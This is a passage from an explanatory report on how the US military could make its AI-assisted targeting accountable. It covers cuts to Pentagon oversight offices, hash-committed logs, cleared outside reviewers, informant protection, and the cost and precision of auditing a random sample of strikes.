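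The Pentagon has also cut back weapons testing. A watchdog found that staff cuts had let weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). The Pentagon then stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports and cut its independent testing office further, saying this would save money (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). In November, experts urged the Pentagon's newly renamed AI office to publish as much as its predecessor had (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

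The small center still built a layer of information about civilians for the Maven Smart System and an AI assistant for staff who check such information. In an exercise, the assistant cut the time for those checks by 97 percent. The Department of War does not say how many errors the assistant made.

### The military's objections

Armies have good reasons to keep some of these records secret. If an army revealed that its program looks for people who change phones often, fighters would stop changing theirs. A recall figure for each district could show them where to hide. But an enemy learns little from a statement that 60 to 90 percent of the people flagged across a whole war were correct targets, so the army can publish that range and withhold the criteria.

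The army can release the details later, on a date fixed in advance. To show that nobody has altered the log, it can publish a digital fingerprint at the start, which is a short code calculated from the files. If anyone changed the files, the code would no longer match. But the army may have replaced the software by the time anyone outside can criticise it. The army may also miss the promised date. The Pentagon itself blames "dysfunction" on outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying documents, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

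Outside reviewers with security clearances could check a claim sooner. GAO's study of the F-117 is a precedent. For AI, reviewers would also need the developer's test results and old software versions, which a company may treat as trade secrets. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that corporate secrecy and military classification make each other worse. The reviewers must be free to choose which cases they examine and to publish the totals, or the army could show them only its successes.

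Protecting informants is harder, because a file that mentions a wedding may identify the guest who reported it, and he could be killed. Reviewers can work with coded names and a grade for each source's past reliability, but they then have to trust whoever assigned the grades. Some cases should stay unresolved because resolving them would expose a source.

The objection about tempo applies more to reviewing cases than to recording them, because software can save its inputs and outputs in a fraction of a second. A study for the center concluded that wars between large armies may require estimates of overall civilian harm instead of an investigation of each incident. Reviewing a random sample of strikes can show whether particular targets were correct, which those estimates can't. A sample of 200 from the 13,500 American strikes on Iran would give about the same precision as 200 drawn from 2,000.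 Human Rights Watch adds that an army can't excuse skipped precautions by citing time pressure created by its own choice to use AI.

The cost also depends more on the size of the sample than on the size of the war. At an assumed 40 hours per case, 200 cases would take 8,000 hours, or a year's work for four or five people. Site visits and security would add to the cost. For comparison, Defense One puts the center's annual budget before the cuts at $7 million and all the military's civilian-protection work at about $80 million.

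Enemies can also forge membership lists or coach witnesses, and an army's own soldiers can falsify evidence. During the 2025 campaign in Yemen, the center advised Central Command on judging how reliable local organisations were as sources. Auditors can look for confirmation from people with different interests, then allow for deception they might have missed. If up to ten of the 120 confirmations and five of the 20 refutations in the invented audit could be false, the accuracy range widens from 60–90 percent to 55–92.5 percent.
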